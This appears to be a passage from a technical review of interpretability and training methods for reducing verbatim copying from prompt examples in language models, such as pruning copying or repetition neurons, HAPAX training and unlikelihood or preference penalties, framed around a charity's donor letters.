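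The same survey describes a second mechanism behind loops, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks. Weakening induction heads may have no effect on these loops.

The charity might get better results from a rule that weakens the heads only when the draft begins to match the boiler sentences, and restores them for the name and sign-off. This would combine the selectivity of a prompt-only filter with a softer penalty, but it would need testing against lowering the matched token's logit, which is much easier to do.

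### Strengthening the heads that suppress copying

Some heads already work against copying, so another option is to strengthen them. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head in GPT-2 small, head 7 in layer 10, with both numbered from zero.

Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", which is already in the text. The suppression head detects this prediction, attends back to that word, and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. Unlike an induction head, which finds a position by what came before it, this head finds the position of a token that the model is about to repeat.

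McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behavior this account explains. They removed everything the head did except suppress tokens that the model was already predicting, then compared the resulting change in output probabilities with the change from removing the head's direct effect altogether. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the effect on ordinary web text. In the cases where the head mattered most, it usually did what the account predicts. For example, after "Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the correct next word was "passwords", it lowered the logit of a third "Adobe".

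Suppression heads also complicate any ablation of copying heads. Suppose a copying head adds 4 to a token's logit and a suppression head responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the copying head also ends the suppression, so the logit falls by only 2.5 and the copying head looks less important than it was. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. In a task where GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, two suppression heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the removal of three copying heads.

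No one seems to have published an attempt to reduce copying by strengthening these heads. The experiment would only require multiplying the head's output by 1.5 or 2. This method's advantage over a presence penalty would be that it acts mainly on words the model is about to repeat and leaves other words from the prompt alone.

It would probably also harm needed copying. Earlier researchers noticed such heads because the heads pushed against the right answer in narrow tasks, including the one about names. When the model is about to write the charity's name, the name is strongly predicted and present in the prompt, which is when the head acts. GPT-2 is also small and old by current standards, so a tester would first have to check whether a newer model has heads that do the same job.

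## Pruning the neurons linked to copying

Switching off attention heads is a rather coarse intervention, because a model has relatively few of them and some have several functions. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads but 458,752 feed-forward neurons, so removing neurons could in principle stop unwanted copying with less harm to the model's other abilities. Ali and colleagues suspected that the same small group of neurons, which they call copying neurons, makes a model favour answers from the examples over the right answer in many different tasks.

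### Scoring and pruning

Ali and colleagues find the neurons with vowel-counting prompts, then use the pruned model for other tasks without further adjustment. The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate 400 vowel-counting prompts with two examples each, and set aside 100 of them for validation.
2. Run the model on the other 300, and pick out the prompts where it wrongly gives an example's answer.
3. On those prompts, score each neuron by how much it shifts probability from the right answer to the example answers.
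4. Normalise each neuron's scores and average them over the prompts.
5. In each block of the model (an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it), try pruning the top-scoring 1% of neurons, then 2%, and so on up to 10%.
6. Keep the block and percentage that give the best accuracy on the validation prompts.

To prune a neuron, the software sets its weights to zero, so the neuron no longer responds to the text.

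The scores in step 3 come from Integrated Gradients, a standard technique for working out how much each part of a model contributes to an output. For each example answer *y*ᵢ, let Δᵢ be its probability minus the probability of the right answer. The software raises the neuron's weight *w* from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measures at each step how fast the gap is changing, and adds up the results:

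$$\text{IG}(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w}{20}\sum_{r=1}^{20}\frac{\partial\,\left|\Delta_i\!\left(\tfrac{r}{20}\,w\right)\right|}{\partial w}$$

Suppose the model answers 5 for "Octopus", where the correct answer is 3. The answer 5 is ahead of 3 by 0.02 when a certain neuron is off and by 0.12 when it is at full strength. The neuron's score for that example answer is then about 0.10, the same as the change in the gap we would measure by switching the neuron off.

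Because the formula takes an absolute value, a neuron that makes the right answer more likely may get no credit for it. Suppose the right answer, 3, has a probability of 0.3, and the two example answers, 5 and 2, have 0.5 and 0.1. A neuron that makes 3 slightly more likely narrows the gap with 5 but widens the gap with 2, and the two effects cancel out.

Step 4 rescales a neuron's scores so that its lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, then takes the average over all *N* scored prompts:

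$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{IG}_k-\text{IG}_{\min}}{\text{IG}_{\max}-\text{IG}_{\min}}$$

As written, the normalisation compares each neuron only with itself. A neuron that scores 0, 0.08 and 0.10 on three prompts gets an *R* of 0.6, while one that scores 0.09, 0.10 and 0.11 gets only 0.5, although its average effect is larger. The ranking therefore favours neurons that are usually near their own maximum, however small that maximum is. Normalising seems to help, though it is not obvious why. When OPT 350M capitalised letters after two examples, pruning raised its accuracy from 72% to 87% with normalisation and to 81% without it.

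The search in steps 5 and 6 selected between 3% and 8% of the neurons in one block, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small it selected 5% of the first block, or about 154 neurons. A model with 32 blocks has 320 combinations to try, and 100 validation prompts are too few to compare that many reliably, so the selection was probably partly luck. This doesn't inflate the results on other tasks, because the search didn't use them. But it makes the comparison with random pruning less fair, because the random control used the percentage that the search had selected, with no search of its own. A stricter control would try many random sets and keep the one that did best on the validation prompts.

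### Where pruning helps

Ali and colleagues tested the pruned models on 18 simple tasks. Seven involve letters or short lists, such as changing a letter to lowercase or giving the largest number in a list. Five involve grammar or word meaning, and six involve facts, such as a country's capital. The table gives the average gain in accuracy with two examples in the prompt, calculated from their results for four of the models.

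| Model | Letters and lists | Grammar and word meaning | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8 points | 13 points | 2 points |
| Bloom 560M | 5 points | 10 points | 1 point |
| OPT 1.3B | 14 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| OPT 2.7B | 7 points | 7 points | 2 points |

The average gain for OPT 1.3B on letters and lists depends heavily on one task, changing letters to lowercase, where accuracy rose from 24% to 83%. Without that task, the average would be about 6 points. With four examples, the model already scored 94% before pruning, so it had little room to improve.

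Pruning hardly helped models name countries' capitals. GPT-2 Small scored 22% with two examples both before and after pruning, and OPT 1.3B rose only from 38% to 40%. This makes sense if pruning reduces copying without adding knowledge. Once a model stops copying, it may produce a lowercase letter if it already could, but if it doesn't know the capital of Egypt, it will probably replace the copied wrong answer with another wrong one.

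The breakdown of errors is more direct evidence that copying fell. When Llama 3 8B counted the objects in a sentence, copying errors made up 10%, 16%, 19% and 24% of its errors with one, two, three and four examples. After pruning, these shares fell to 4%, 10%, 12% and 15%. Accuracy also improved, so the number of copying errors must have fallen by at least 37% in each case.

Ali and colleagues also counted copying errors in three smaller models on lowercase letters, plurals and "-ing" forms, and found that pruning reduced these errors considerably. The word tasks are better evidence than vowel counting, because a wrong word is very unlikely to match an example by chance. However, for the random-pruning control, they measured only accuracy, not copying errors.

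Accuracy gains were modest in larger models. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy on film reviews rose from 87.3% to 89.8% with two examples, but only from 92.0% to 92.2% with four. On the four grammar tasks, Llama 3 8B gained five points with one example but only one point with four examples. Pruning did better on film reviews and object counting than two other methods, one that gives some examples more weight than others and one that searches automatically for a better instruction.

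Pruning also helped less as prompts grew longer. Ali and colleagues gave Bloom 560M and OPT 350M up to 64 examples of the word tasks. Pruning still helped, but most of the gain for Bloom came with the first 20 examples or so. For short-answer tasks like these, anyone who can't edit the model's weights could add more examples instead. That wouldn't suit the charity, because every extra letter gives the model more sentences to copy.

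### Are they really copying neurons?

Pruning by score has an effect that random pruning does not, although the size of the difference varies, as the earlier comparison on antonyms and capital letters showed. The choice of score also matters. Ali and colleagues also tried scoring neurons by their effect on the probability of the model's top answer, instead of on the gap between copied and right answers. For OPT 350M on capital letters with two examples, pruning by this score left accuracy at 72%, the same as with no pruning. So the method depends on comparing the right answer with the copied one, not just on finding influential neurons.

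They also tested whether vowel counting was essential by using two other tasks to find the neurons, namely giving antonyms and matching people to the languages they speak. The table shows the gain on the four grammar tasks with two examples in the prompt.

| Model | Neurons found with vowel counting | With antonyms | With people and languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 points | 4 points | 3 points |
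| Bloom 560M | 11 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| OPT 1.3B | 12 points | 2 points | 5 points |

Every task led to some improvement, so Ali and colleagues conclude that vowel counting is not uniquely special. But for two of these three models, it worked far better than the other tasks. If the same neurons caused copying in every task, we might expect the three searches to find roughly the same ones and give similar gains. A simple check would be to count the neurons the searches had in common, but Ali and colleagues didn't report this number.

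The location of the neurons raises another doubt. In five of the ten models with a listed location, the search chose the first block. Two of those five are versions of Mamba, which has no attention heads, but the other three are transformers. An induction head depends on an earlier layer, so neurons in the first block can't be passing on an answer that an induction head has found. They may instead affect how the model represents words and numbers from the start, in a way that makes later copying more likely. The name "copying neuron" may therefore be misleading about what these neurons do, even though pruning them reduces copying.

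After fine-tuning on vowel counting, accuracy on grammar stayed the same or fell by one to three points. This fine-tuning is a weak baseline, however, because it mostly teaches the model to count vowels.

### Task vectors and induction heads

Ali and colleagues suggest that copying neurons make it harder for a model to recognise the task. To test this, they extracted task vectors (saved activations that can replace a set of examples) from models with and without these neurons. They tested four models on tasks such as plurals, capitals and the next letter of the alphabet. Vectors from the pruned models gave higher accuracy, as we would expect if pruning makes the model's record of the task clearer.

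Using a task vector takes two runs, one to create it and one to answer a new question with it. If both runs used the pruned model, the improvement could have come from the second run rather than from a change in the vector. In OPT 2.7B the pruned neurons are in block 19, so pruning can't change a vector taken from an earlier layer, only what the model then does with it. A researcher could separate the two effects by inserting vectors from the pruned model into the original one, and vice versa. Ali and colleagues don't report this experiment.

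They also examined how pruning affects induction heads. They took the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2% with the lowest, then used Integrated Gradients to measure how much each group contributed to the model's predictions on 100 prompts.

| Model | Top 2%, before | Top 2%, after | Bottom 2%, before | Bottom 2%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
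| Llama 3 | 0.162 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

The induction heads contributed slightly more after pruning. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that pruning leaves the heads intact and removes neurons that push the model towards copying regardless of the task. That would help the charity, because the heads could still copy its name. But the changes are small, and the researchers report no margin of error. The measure also covers the heads' contribution to whatever the model predicts, so it doesn't distinguish between a head that helps to produce the right answer and one that helps to produce a copy.

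### What pruning costs

After pruning, models still seem to copy fairly well when a task requires it. On RULER, a benchmark that includes finding and repeating short facts hidden in a long text, the average score of Llama 3.1 fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%. The largest drop, from 92.6% to 92.1%, was at the longest length, 128,000 tokens. On a benchmark with separate tests of exact copying, the scores of three Llama models rose by one to five percentage points.

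Some of the 18 simple tasks also test copying from the question. To answer "q, b, e, s → s", the model has to repeat the last item in the list. Pruning raised accuracy on this task for OPT 1.3B, from 62% to 74% with two examples, but lowered it for GPT-2 Medium, from 78% to 75%. None of these tests involves a long quotation, so pruned models still need to be tested on long quotations.

Pruning hardly changed general knowledge. Llama 3 8B stayed within 0.3 percentage points of its original score in all four subject groups of MMLU. Another model compared general answers from Llama 2 and its pruned version, and chose the pruned version's answers 51.5% of the time, which is close to a tie.

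Pruning raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text from 5.184 to 5.819, a worrying increase of 12%. In the other nine models tested, perplexity rose by less than 2%. Ali and colleagues describe the damage across models as minimal, which seems too generous for Llama 3 8B. The increase means that the typical probability this model gives the actual next token fell from 19.3% to 17.2%, which makes a typical 20-token passage about ten times less likely. Ali and colleagues don't say which block and percentage they pruned in the Llama models, so we can't tell whether a heavier cut caused the rise.

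One possible explanation is that Wikipedia articles repeat names and phrases, and a model that copies less will predict those repeats less well. A tester could check this by measuring perplexity separately for repeated and new tokens in each article. If only the repeated tokens became harder to predict, the pruning would have damaged the kind of copying that the charity needs for its name and sign-off. If both kinds became harder to predict, the damage would be more general.

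### From short answers to letters

The study provides only limited evidence about the charity's problem because Ali and colleagues did not measure verbatim reuse in long text. They did test some answers of more than one token, such as "South Dakota" for a national park, and Bloom 560M improved from 6% to 15% on that task with two examples. But an answer of two or three words is very different from a copied sentence. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the results may not hold above 100 billion.

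A gap between two numbers also may not reliably predict what happens in a letter. The vowel prompt involves a single choice between a copied answer and the right one, whereas the boiler sentence involves a choice at every word. Pruning might reduce copying in the vowel prompt but have little effect on the boiler sentence, or the reverse.

The method would be more relevant if it used letters to find the neurons, because it would then target the right kind of copying. The tester could stop drafts at several points in the copied sentence and compare the probability of the sentence's next word with that of a suitable alternative from a letter written by hand. After "Your kindness will", for example, the score could measure how much each neuron raises the probability of "keep" relative to "help". The tester would score the same neurons on the charity's name and prune only those that matter for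 the sentence but not for the name. This would take more work than counting vowels, since many alternatives would be acceptable at each point.

### Neurons that are active in loops

A separate line of research starts from repetition loops. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, had each of four models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters generate 1,000 texts that fell into a loop. A text qualified if the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. They took the loop to begin where the repeated text started for the second time, then compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before that point (*a*) and the 30 tokens from that point on (*ā*):

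$$\Delta_n=\bar{a}_n-a_n$$

If a neuron's activation averages 0.2 before the loop and 0.9 after it begins, the difference is 0.7. The neurons with the largest differences count as repetition neurons. This method is simpler than Integrated Gradients because it only requires reading the activations.

A neuron could be more active during a loop without helping to cause it, so Hiraoka and Inui took 100 new looping texts for each model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where the loop began. This reduced the number of texts that looped by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and worked better than switching off random neurons. The repetition neurons therefore help cause loops, but most loops continued without them.

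Hiraoka and Inui added 1.0 to the neurons' activations partway through texts that did not loop. In a typical case, the model finished its current sentence and then began to repeat sentences it had written earlier. So the neurons may promote copying from earlier text in general, not just continuing a loop. If so, they could also promote copying from a sample letter in the prompt. The evidence is limited, because doing the same to random neurons also produced many repetitive texts, though fewer.

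### Why depth matters

Repetition neurons are most common in the last layer, with a second concentration around the middle of the model. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) tested whether the two groups do different things. They switched off 250 repetition neurons at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, either in the middle layers (40–60% of the way through the model) or in the last fifth of the layers.

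The tasks were versions of Crosbie and Shutova's tests, with "Foo" as the label for inputs that follow a pattern and "Bar" for inputs that follow no single pattern. For comparison, Doan and colleagues also switched off the 31 attention heads (3%) with the highest prefix-matching scores.

The table shows changes in recall for prompts with ten examples. Recall is the percentage of inputs of each kind that the model labelled correctly. The first number in each cell is for inputs that follow the pattern, and the second is for those that don't.

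| Pattern | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off | Top 3% of heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pair, "X H X H" | −4 / +3 | −43 / +22 | −77 / +15 |
| Repeated letter, "V D D D" | −2 / +3 | −56 / +25 | −77 / +19 |
| Mirrored letters, "X B V B X" | −7 / +7 | −68 / +43 | −75 / +38 |
| Fruit and animal | −2 / 0 | −38 / +5 | −53 / +3 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | −5 / +2 | −59 / +21 | −63 / +18 |

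Removing the middle neurons made little difference, and switching off neurons in the first fifth of the model had almost no effect. But removing the late neurons or the heads made the model miss most of the patterns it had previously recognised.

The falls in recall exaggerate the damage, however, because as the model missed more patterns, it also labelled more of the other inputs correctly. Doan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of bias towards seeing repetition, but a model that had started to answer "Bar" more often would give the same result. There were equally many inputs of each kind, so the change in overall accuracy is the average of the two numbers in a cell. The losses in accuracy are still serious for the late neurons (11 to 19 points) and the heads (19 to 31 points), but are at most about 1.4 points for the middle neurons.

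The results for fewer heads support this reading. Switching off the top 1% of heads barely changed recall for the patterns, but it lowered recall for the other inputs by 19 to 47 points. The model apparently began to answer "Foo" too often, the reverse of what it did with 3% of heads off. Overall accuracy on the repeated-pair task fell by about 23 points, a loss that recall for the patterns alone would not show.

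Switching off the heads and the late neurons together did the most damage, reducing recall for the patterns by over 90% in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that induction heads detect the repeated structure and then activate the repetition neurons. But if the neurons depended only on those heads, switching off the neurons as well should have made no further difference. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive information from elsewhere, perhaps from weaker induction heads. Recording the neurons' activations with the heads switched off would test the proposed chain more directly.

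Switching off either the middle or the late neurons also reduced repetition in 100 looping texts, by up to 40% for the late ones. Doan and colleagues therefore recommend removing the middle neurons, which seems to offer some of the benefit with much less harm to learning from examples.

They tested this recommendation on translation into English from Czech, German and Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the middle neurons lowered the score by at most 0.8 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a human translation. Removing the late neurons lowered it by 5.8 to 12.0 points without examples and by 3.6 to 8.2 points with five examples. On film reviews with five examples, the model's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, was 0.889 with all neurons in place, 0.896 without the middle neurons and 0.857 without the late ones. Removing random neurons from the late layers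 gave 0.901, so the drop depended on which late neurons were removed.

The severe damage to translation didn't occur in the other models. In Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing the late neurons never lowered the translation score by a full point, and it raised Qwen's scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points when the prompt had no examples. The risk of removing late neurons therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, so any layer needs testing before it is treated as safe or unsafe.

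The translation test also doesn't show that removing the middle neurons reduced repetition. Less repetition should have raised a measure of word-pair variety, but the measure fell very slightly in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers didn't count phrases that the model had copied from the five example translations, which would have been a useful measure of verbatim reuse and needed only the examples and outputs they already had.

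### Are they the same neurons?

Copying neurons and repetition neurons may be closely related, since both help a model reproduce earlier text. But the methods for finding them differ in ways that could easily select different neurons.

| | Copying neurons | Repetition neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to find them | Vowel prompts with a wrong answer copied from an example | The model's own text before and after a loop begins |
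| What the score measures | Effect on the probabilities of the copied and right answers | Increase in activation |
| Where they are | One block, chosen by a search and often the first | Mostly the last layer, with more around the middle |
| Result of removing them | More right answers on most simple tasks | Fewer loops, with large losses on pattern tasks if the late ones go |

Copying neurons and repetition neurons differ in location, which suggests that they overlap little in at least some models. GPT-2 Small's copying neurons are in the first block, for instance, while repetition neurons tend to be much later. Nobody seems to have measured the overlap in a single model. This is a serious gap, because the measurement would help show whether a fix for loops is likely to stop copying from examples.

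The overlap would be easy to measure. Suppose the copying neurons are 5% of the 14,336 neurons in one middle block of Llama 3.1 8B, and 250 repetition neurons are spread evenly over the seven middle blocks. That block would contain about 36 repetition neurons, and about two of them would also be copying neurons by chance. An overlap of 15 would be good evidence of a shared mechanism.

A low overlap would not be conclusive, because different neurons can contribute to the same behaviour. The tester should also swap the tests by pruning the copying neurons and counting loops, then switching off the repetition neurons and counting copying errors on the vowel prompt. Neither set is an obvious choice for the charity's letter, because researchers did not find either one by looking at sentences copied from an example. However, the tester could use the same method on drafts that copy from a sample,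 comparing activations on the 30 tokens before the copying starts with those on the copied tokens. This would find the neurons that are most active when the model reuses an example, and switching them off would show whether they help cause the copying.

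## Training models that copy less

Pruning neurons and switching off heads both start with a model that has already learned to copy. A developer who controls the training can instead change what the model learns, but this takes far more computing power. Şahin and colleagues needed eight data-centre graphics processors for three days to train each of their main models, which have only a billion parameters. The charity couldn't do this itself, but it could use a model that someone else had trained to copy less.

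### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Şahin and colleagues changed only which tokens count towards the loss. Their method, HAPAX, skips the second token of any adjacent pair that has already appeared in the text. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

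In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat saw the bird", with each word as one token, every token up to "and" counts because no pair has occurred twice by then. The rest of the sentence works as follows.

| Pair | Has the pair occurred before? | Does its second token count? |
|---|---|---|
| and, the | No | Yes |
| the, cat | Yes | No |
| cat, saw | Yes | No |
| saw, the | Yes | No |
| the, bird | No | Yes |

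If *U* is the set of positions that count, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{t\in U}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

The model still reads the skipped tokens as context, but their predictions don't affect its weights.

This rule removes the incentive to copy and also trains the model to expect something new after a familiar token. A token counts only if it has never followed the same preceding token earlier in the text, so any prediction a strict induction head makes at a counted position is wrong. In the example, the head would raise the logits of "cat" and "dog" just before "bird". This training may explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two of the top ten in a normally trained model.

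A stricter variant also skips near-matches. "National" with a space in front and "National" without one are different tokens, but the model represents them with similar vectors, so copying one could still help predict the other. The variant treats two tokens as matching if their vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.3, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The two versions of "National" score 0.84. The threshold is deliberately low, so it also matches many tokens that aren't variants of each other.

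### How much copying remained

The main models processed 41.7 billion tokens. HAPAX skipped 31.7% of them and the stricter variant 52.5%. By the end of training, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower with HAPAX than with normal training, and 89% lower with the stricter variant.

The comparison described earlier, with a control that skipped random tokens, was made after only 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps. HAPAX had lowered this accuracy by about 86% at that point, so some copying seems to have returned later in training.

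Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads directly. Penalising these heads' attention pattern weakened it, but the model could still copy because it learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. They also tried resetting any head whose prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3, but a small model trained this way developed about three times as many induction heads as usual. As long as copying helps predict the training text, a model can apparently learn another way to do it.

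### Effects on learning from examples

Şahin and colleagues tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The table shows average accuracy on the usual tests and on target-excluded tests, where copying can't produce a correct answer.

| Tasks | Normal training | HAPAX | Normal, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and counting (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
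| Grammar and word meaning (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The most encouraging results are on grammar tasks, where HAPAX raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.2% on past tenses and from 63.9% to 76.6% on plurals. The right answer is hardly ever among the examples for these tasks, so the two kinds of test give nearly the same figures. The gains could come from fewer copied answers, but Şahin and colleagues did not count copying errors.

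Results on the whole-sentence tasks look very different, probably because these tasks have few possible answers. On one that asks for the sentiment of a text, HAPAX lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 17.4% with the usual examples, but raised it from 2.7% to 36.8% when the target was excluded from the examples.

In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model scored 28.8% on sentiment with the usual examples and 86.7% when the right answer was missing from them. If the choice is between "positive" and "negative", guessing would be right half the time, so 28.8% suggests that the model tends to avoid labels it has already seen. The training rule would produce this tendency, because a label that repeats after the same token never counts towards the loss. Some of HAPAX's advantage on target-excluded tests therefore comes from avoiding the example answers rather than from doing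 the task better.

The vowel prompt could have the same problem. On the closest task in the study, counting the letters in a word, HAPAX scored 6.6% with the usual examples and 15.4% when the examples excluded the target answer. A model trained this way might therefore avoid answering "5" even for a word with five vowels.

Across all 34 tasks, the larger HAPAX model scored 25.2% against 23.0% for normal training, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the target excluded, so the benefit was not limited to the smallest models. Şahin and colleagues trained the stricter variant only at the smaller size. It did worse than normal training on both tests, averaging 10.9% and 12.8%, evidently because skipping half of the text removes much that a model needs to learn.

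### What the model loses

HAPAX made the model much worse at copying when the task required it. When asked to pick the first of three listed items, the normally trained model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%, which is worse than picking at random. Accuracy at finding a person's name in a news sentence fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. For the charity, which needs the model to copy the new donor's name and the charity's own, these losses would outweigh any gain on plurals.

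The model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. At step 5,000, the validation loss, measured on text kept out of training, was 3.76 with HAPAX, 2.67 with normal training and 2.70 with random skipping. The typical probability given to the actual next token was therefore 2.3% with HAPAX, compared with 6.9% with normal training. Predictions worsened mostly on repeated text. At the positions that Şahin and colleagues checked where copying could not help, the HAPAX model's loss was slightly lower than the normal model's.

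Fluency seems to have improved. Another language model rated 100 continuations from each model. It judged 84% of those from the normal model not fluent, largely because they soon became repetitive. HAPAX produced "somewhat fluent" text 70% more often than the normal model. We can learn little about current models from this comparison, because they rarely write so badly.

The main results come from one training run per method. Two more pairs of runs with different random seeds showed the same broad trends, although they used other hardware and a different number format. All the models are very small, and none were later trained to follow instructions.

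### Does learning a task depend on copying?

The HAPAX results are good evidence that a model can learn abstractive tasks without the sudden growth of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues linked to in-context learning. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them suddenly and early in training. Only one head did so in the HAPAX model, and the increase was gradual. Yet both models began to improve on the target-excluded tests at about the same time.

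The HAPAX model kept about a third of the normal model's ability to repeat random sequences, so its results don't show that a model could learn these tasks with no copying at all. It also developed function-vector heads and concept induction heads, and its concept induction heads scored about as highly as the normal model's. A model trained this way might therefore still paraphrase the boiler sentence.

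Removing copying also doesn't teach a model what to do instead. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with made-up words. One prompt defines the ending "-or" for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", and gives the example "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model must then translate "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example writes "wug-or-um". This error is subtler than copying a whole answer, because "wug-or-um" appears nowhere in the prompt.

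Of 17 models, six strongly favoured the copied ending and eight strongly favoured the correct one. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied while the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 did not, so size did not determine which ending a model favoured.

Yang and colleagues then continued training a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty on ten heads that favoured the copied answer. The heads almost stopped attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still never wrote the right word. Practice worked much better in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, where they replaced 3% of the training text with documents that define endings and then give exercises in combining them. At the start, the copied answer had 82% of the total probability assigned to the copied and right answers. After 50 million tokens, its share was close to zero, and the model wrote the right word 56% of the time. By the end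 of training, the model was nearly always right, and its loss on general text had changed by less than 0.001.

The skill did not transfer well to other tasks. Other models trained on similar documents showed no reliable gain on two tests of combining rules. Training models to apply definitions from real documents, in a separate set of exercises, raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on two classification tasks with made-up labels, but did not change results on the word-ending test. A developer who wants fewer borrowed sentences in letters would therefore probably have to train on tasks that resemble letter writing, with an old letter in the prompt and a newly written one as the target.

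### Penalising copied text during training

HAPAX withholds credit for predicting repeated text. Unlikelihood training goes further and penalises the model for writing it. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied it to chatbots that copied too much from their context. The chatbot writes a reply during training, and the software finds every token in it that belongs to a sequence already in the context. It then adds this term to the ordinary loss, with a weight that the developer chooses:

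$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{copied}}\log\bigl(1-p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the context and *y* is the reply. If the model gave a copied token a probability of 10%, the term adds about 0.1 to the loss, but at 95% it adds 3.0. The penalty is therefore largest when the model copies most confidently, which is when contrasting two prompts has the least effect.

In one test, the chatbot used a Wikipedia passage to answer. The F1 score in the table measures the word overlap between its reply and a human's.

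| Reply | Sequences copied from the context | Sequences repeated within the reply | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 16.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Normal training | 44.1% | 1.4% | 0.368 |
| Penalty on copying the context | 22.9% | 3.7% | 0.346 |
| Penalty on both kinds of repetition | 31.3% | 0.9% | 0.358 |

The penalty halved the copying and lowered F1 modestly. It also made the chatbot repeat itself more, and correcting the repetition brought back some of the copying. In casual conversation, where the context included a short description of the chatbot's persona, the same penalty cut copying from 11.3% to 3.3%, and F1 fell only from 0.199 to 0.194.

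This is the closest published training result to the charity's problem, because Li and colleagues measured word-for-word copying from the prompt in free text. However, the context contained facts and earlier conversation, but no worked examples. The penalty also treats a name like any other sequence. To adapt the penalty, a developer could count only sequences from the example, leaving out names, layout and anything else the new letter should share with it. The right amount of copying isn't zero, since the human figure was 16.0%.

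Preference training gives the model pairs of outputs and teaches it to favour one of them. In a common version, direct preference optimization, the loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where *y* with the subscript *w* is the preferred output and with *l* the rejected one, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred output becomes more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than the rejected one. The constant β controls how strongly each change counts.

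Developers have used preference training mainly against the copying of memorised training data. *ParaPO* (2025) describes finding passages that a model can recite, paraphrasing each one, and training the model to prefer the paraphrase. *CopyShield* (2026) uses 800 pairs of responses, most of which favour a refusal over the output that copies most from a protected text. Pairs for factual questions favour an answer over a refusal, so that the model keeps answering them.

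No published study seems to use preference pairs to train models against copying from a prompt's examples, though the pairs would be fairly easy to make. The rejected letter could be a draft containing the boiler sentence, and the preferred letter could be the same draft with a new sentence about books in its place. A paraphrase of the boiler sentence would not work as the replacement, because it would still thank the donor for a warm winter. Following the design of *CopyShield*, other pairs should reject drafts that get the charity's name or layout wrong. Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid everything in the sample.

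A penalty may also have little effect if copying helps the model with its main task. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's prompt contained hints it was not supposed to reveal. The hints leaked into more of the model's output as training went on. A penalty reduced the leaks, but not substantially, and task performance stayed the same.

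### Copying source text into reasoning

*Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of training against prompt copying, but it concerns copying into a model's reasoning rather than the copying of prompt examples. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the study found that when the prompt is long, models often fill this reasoning with passages copied from it. The study measured the overlap rate, the share of all runs of *n* tokens in the reasoning that also occur in the prompt.

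Seven models received arithmetic problems hidden in long texts. With 8,000 tokens of text, the overlap for three-token runs (*n* = 3) ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. The overlap rose with text length in every model. At 64,000 tokens, it had risen from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. Part of this rise may be accidental, since a longer prompt contains more three-token runs to match. But the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 also reached 52.7% for ten-token runs, which is very unlikely to be chance.

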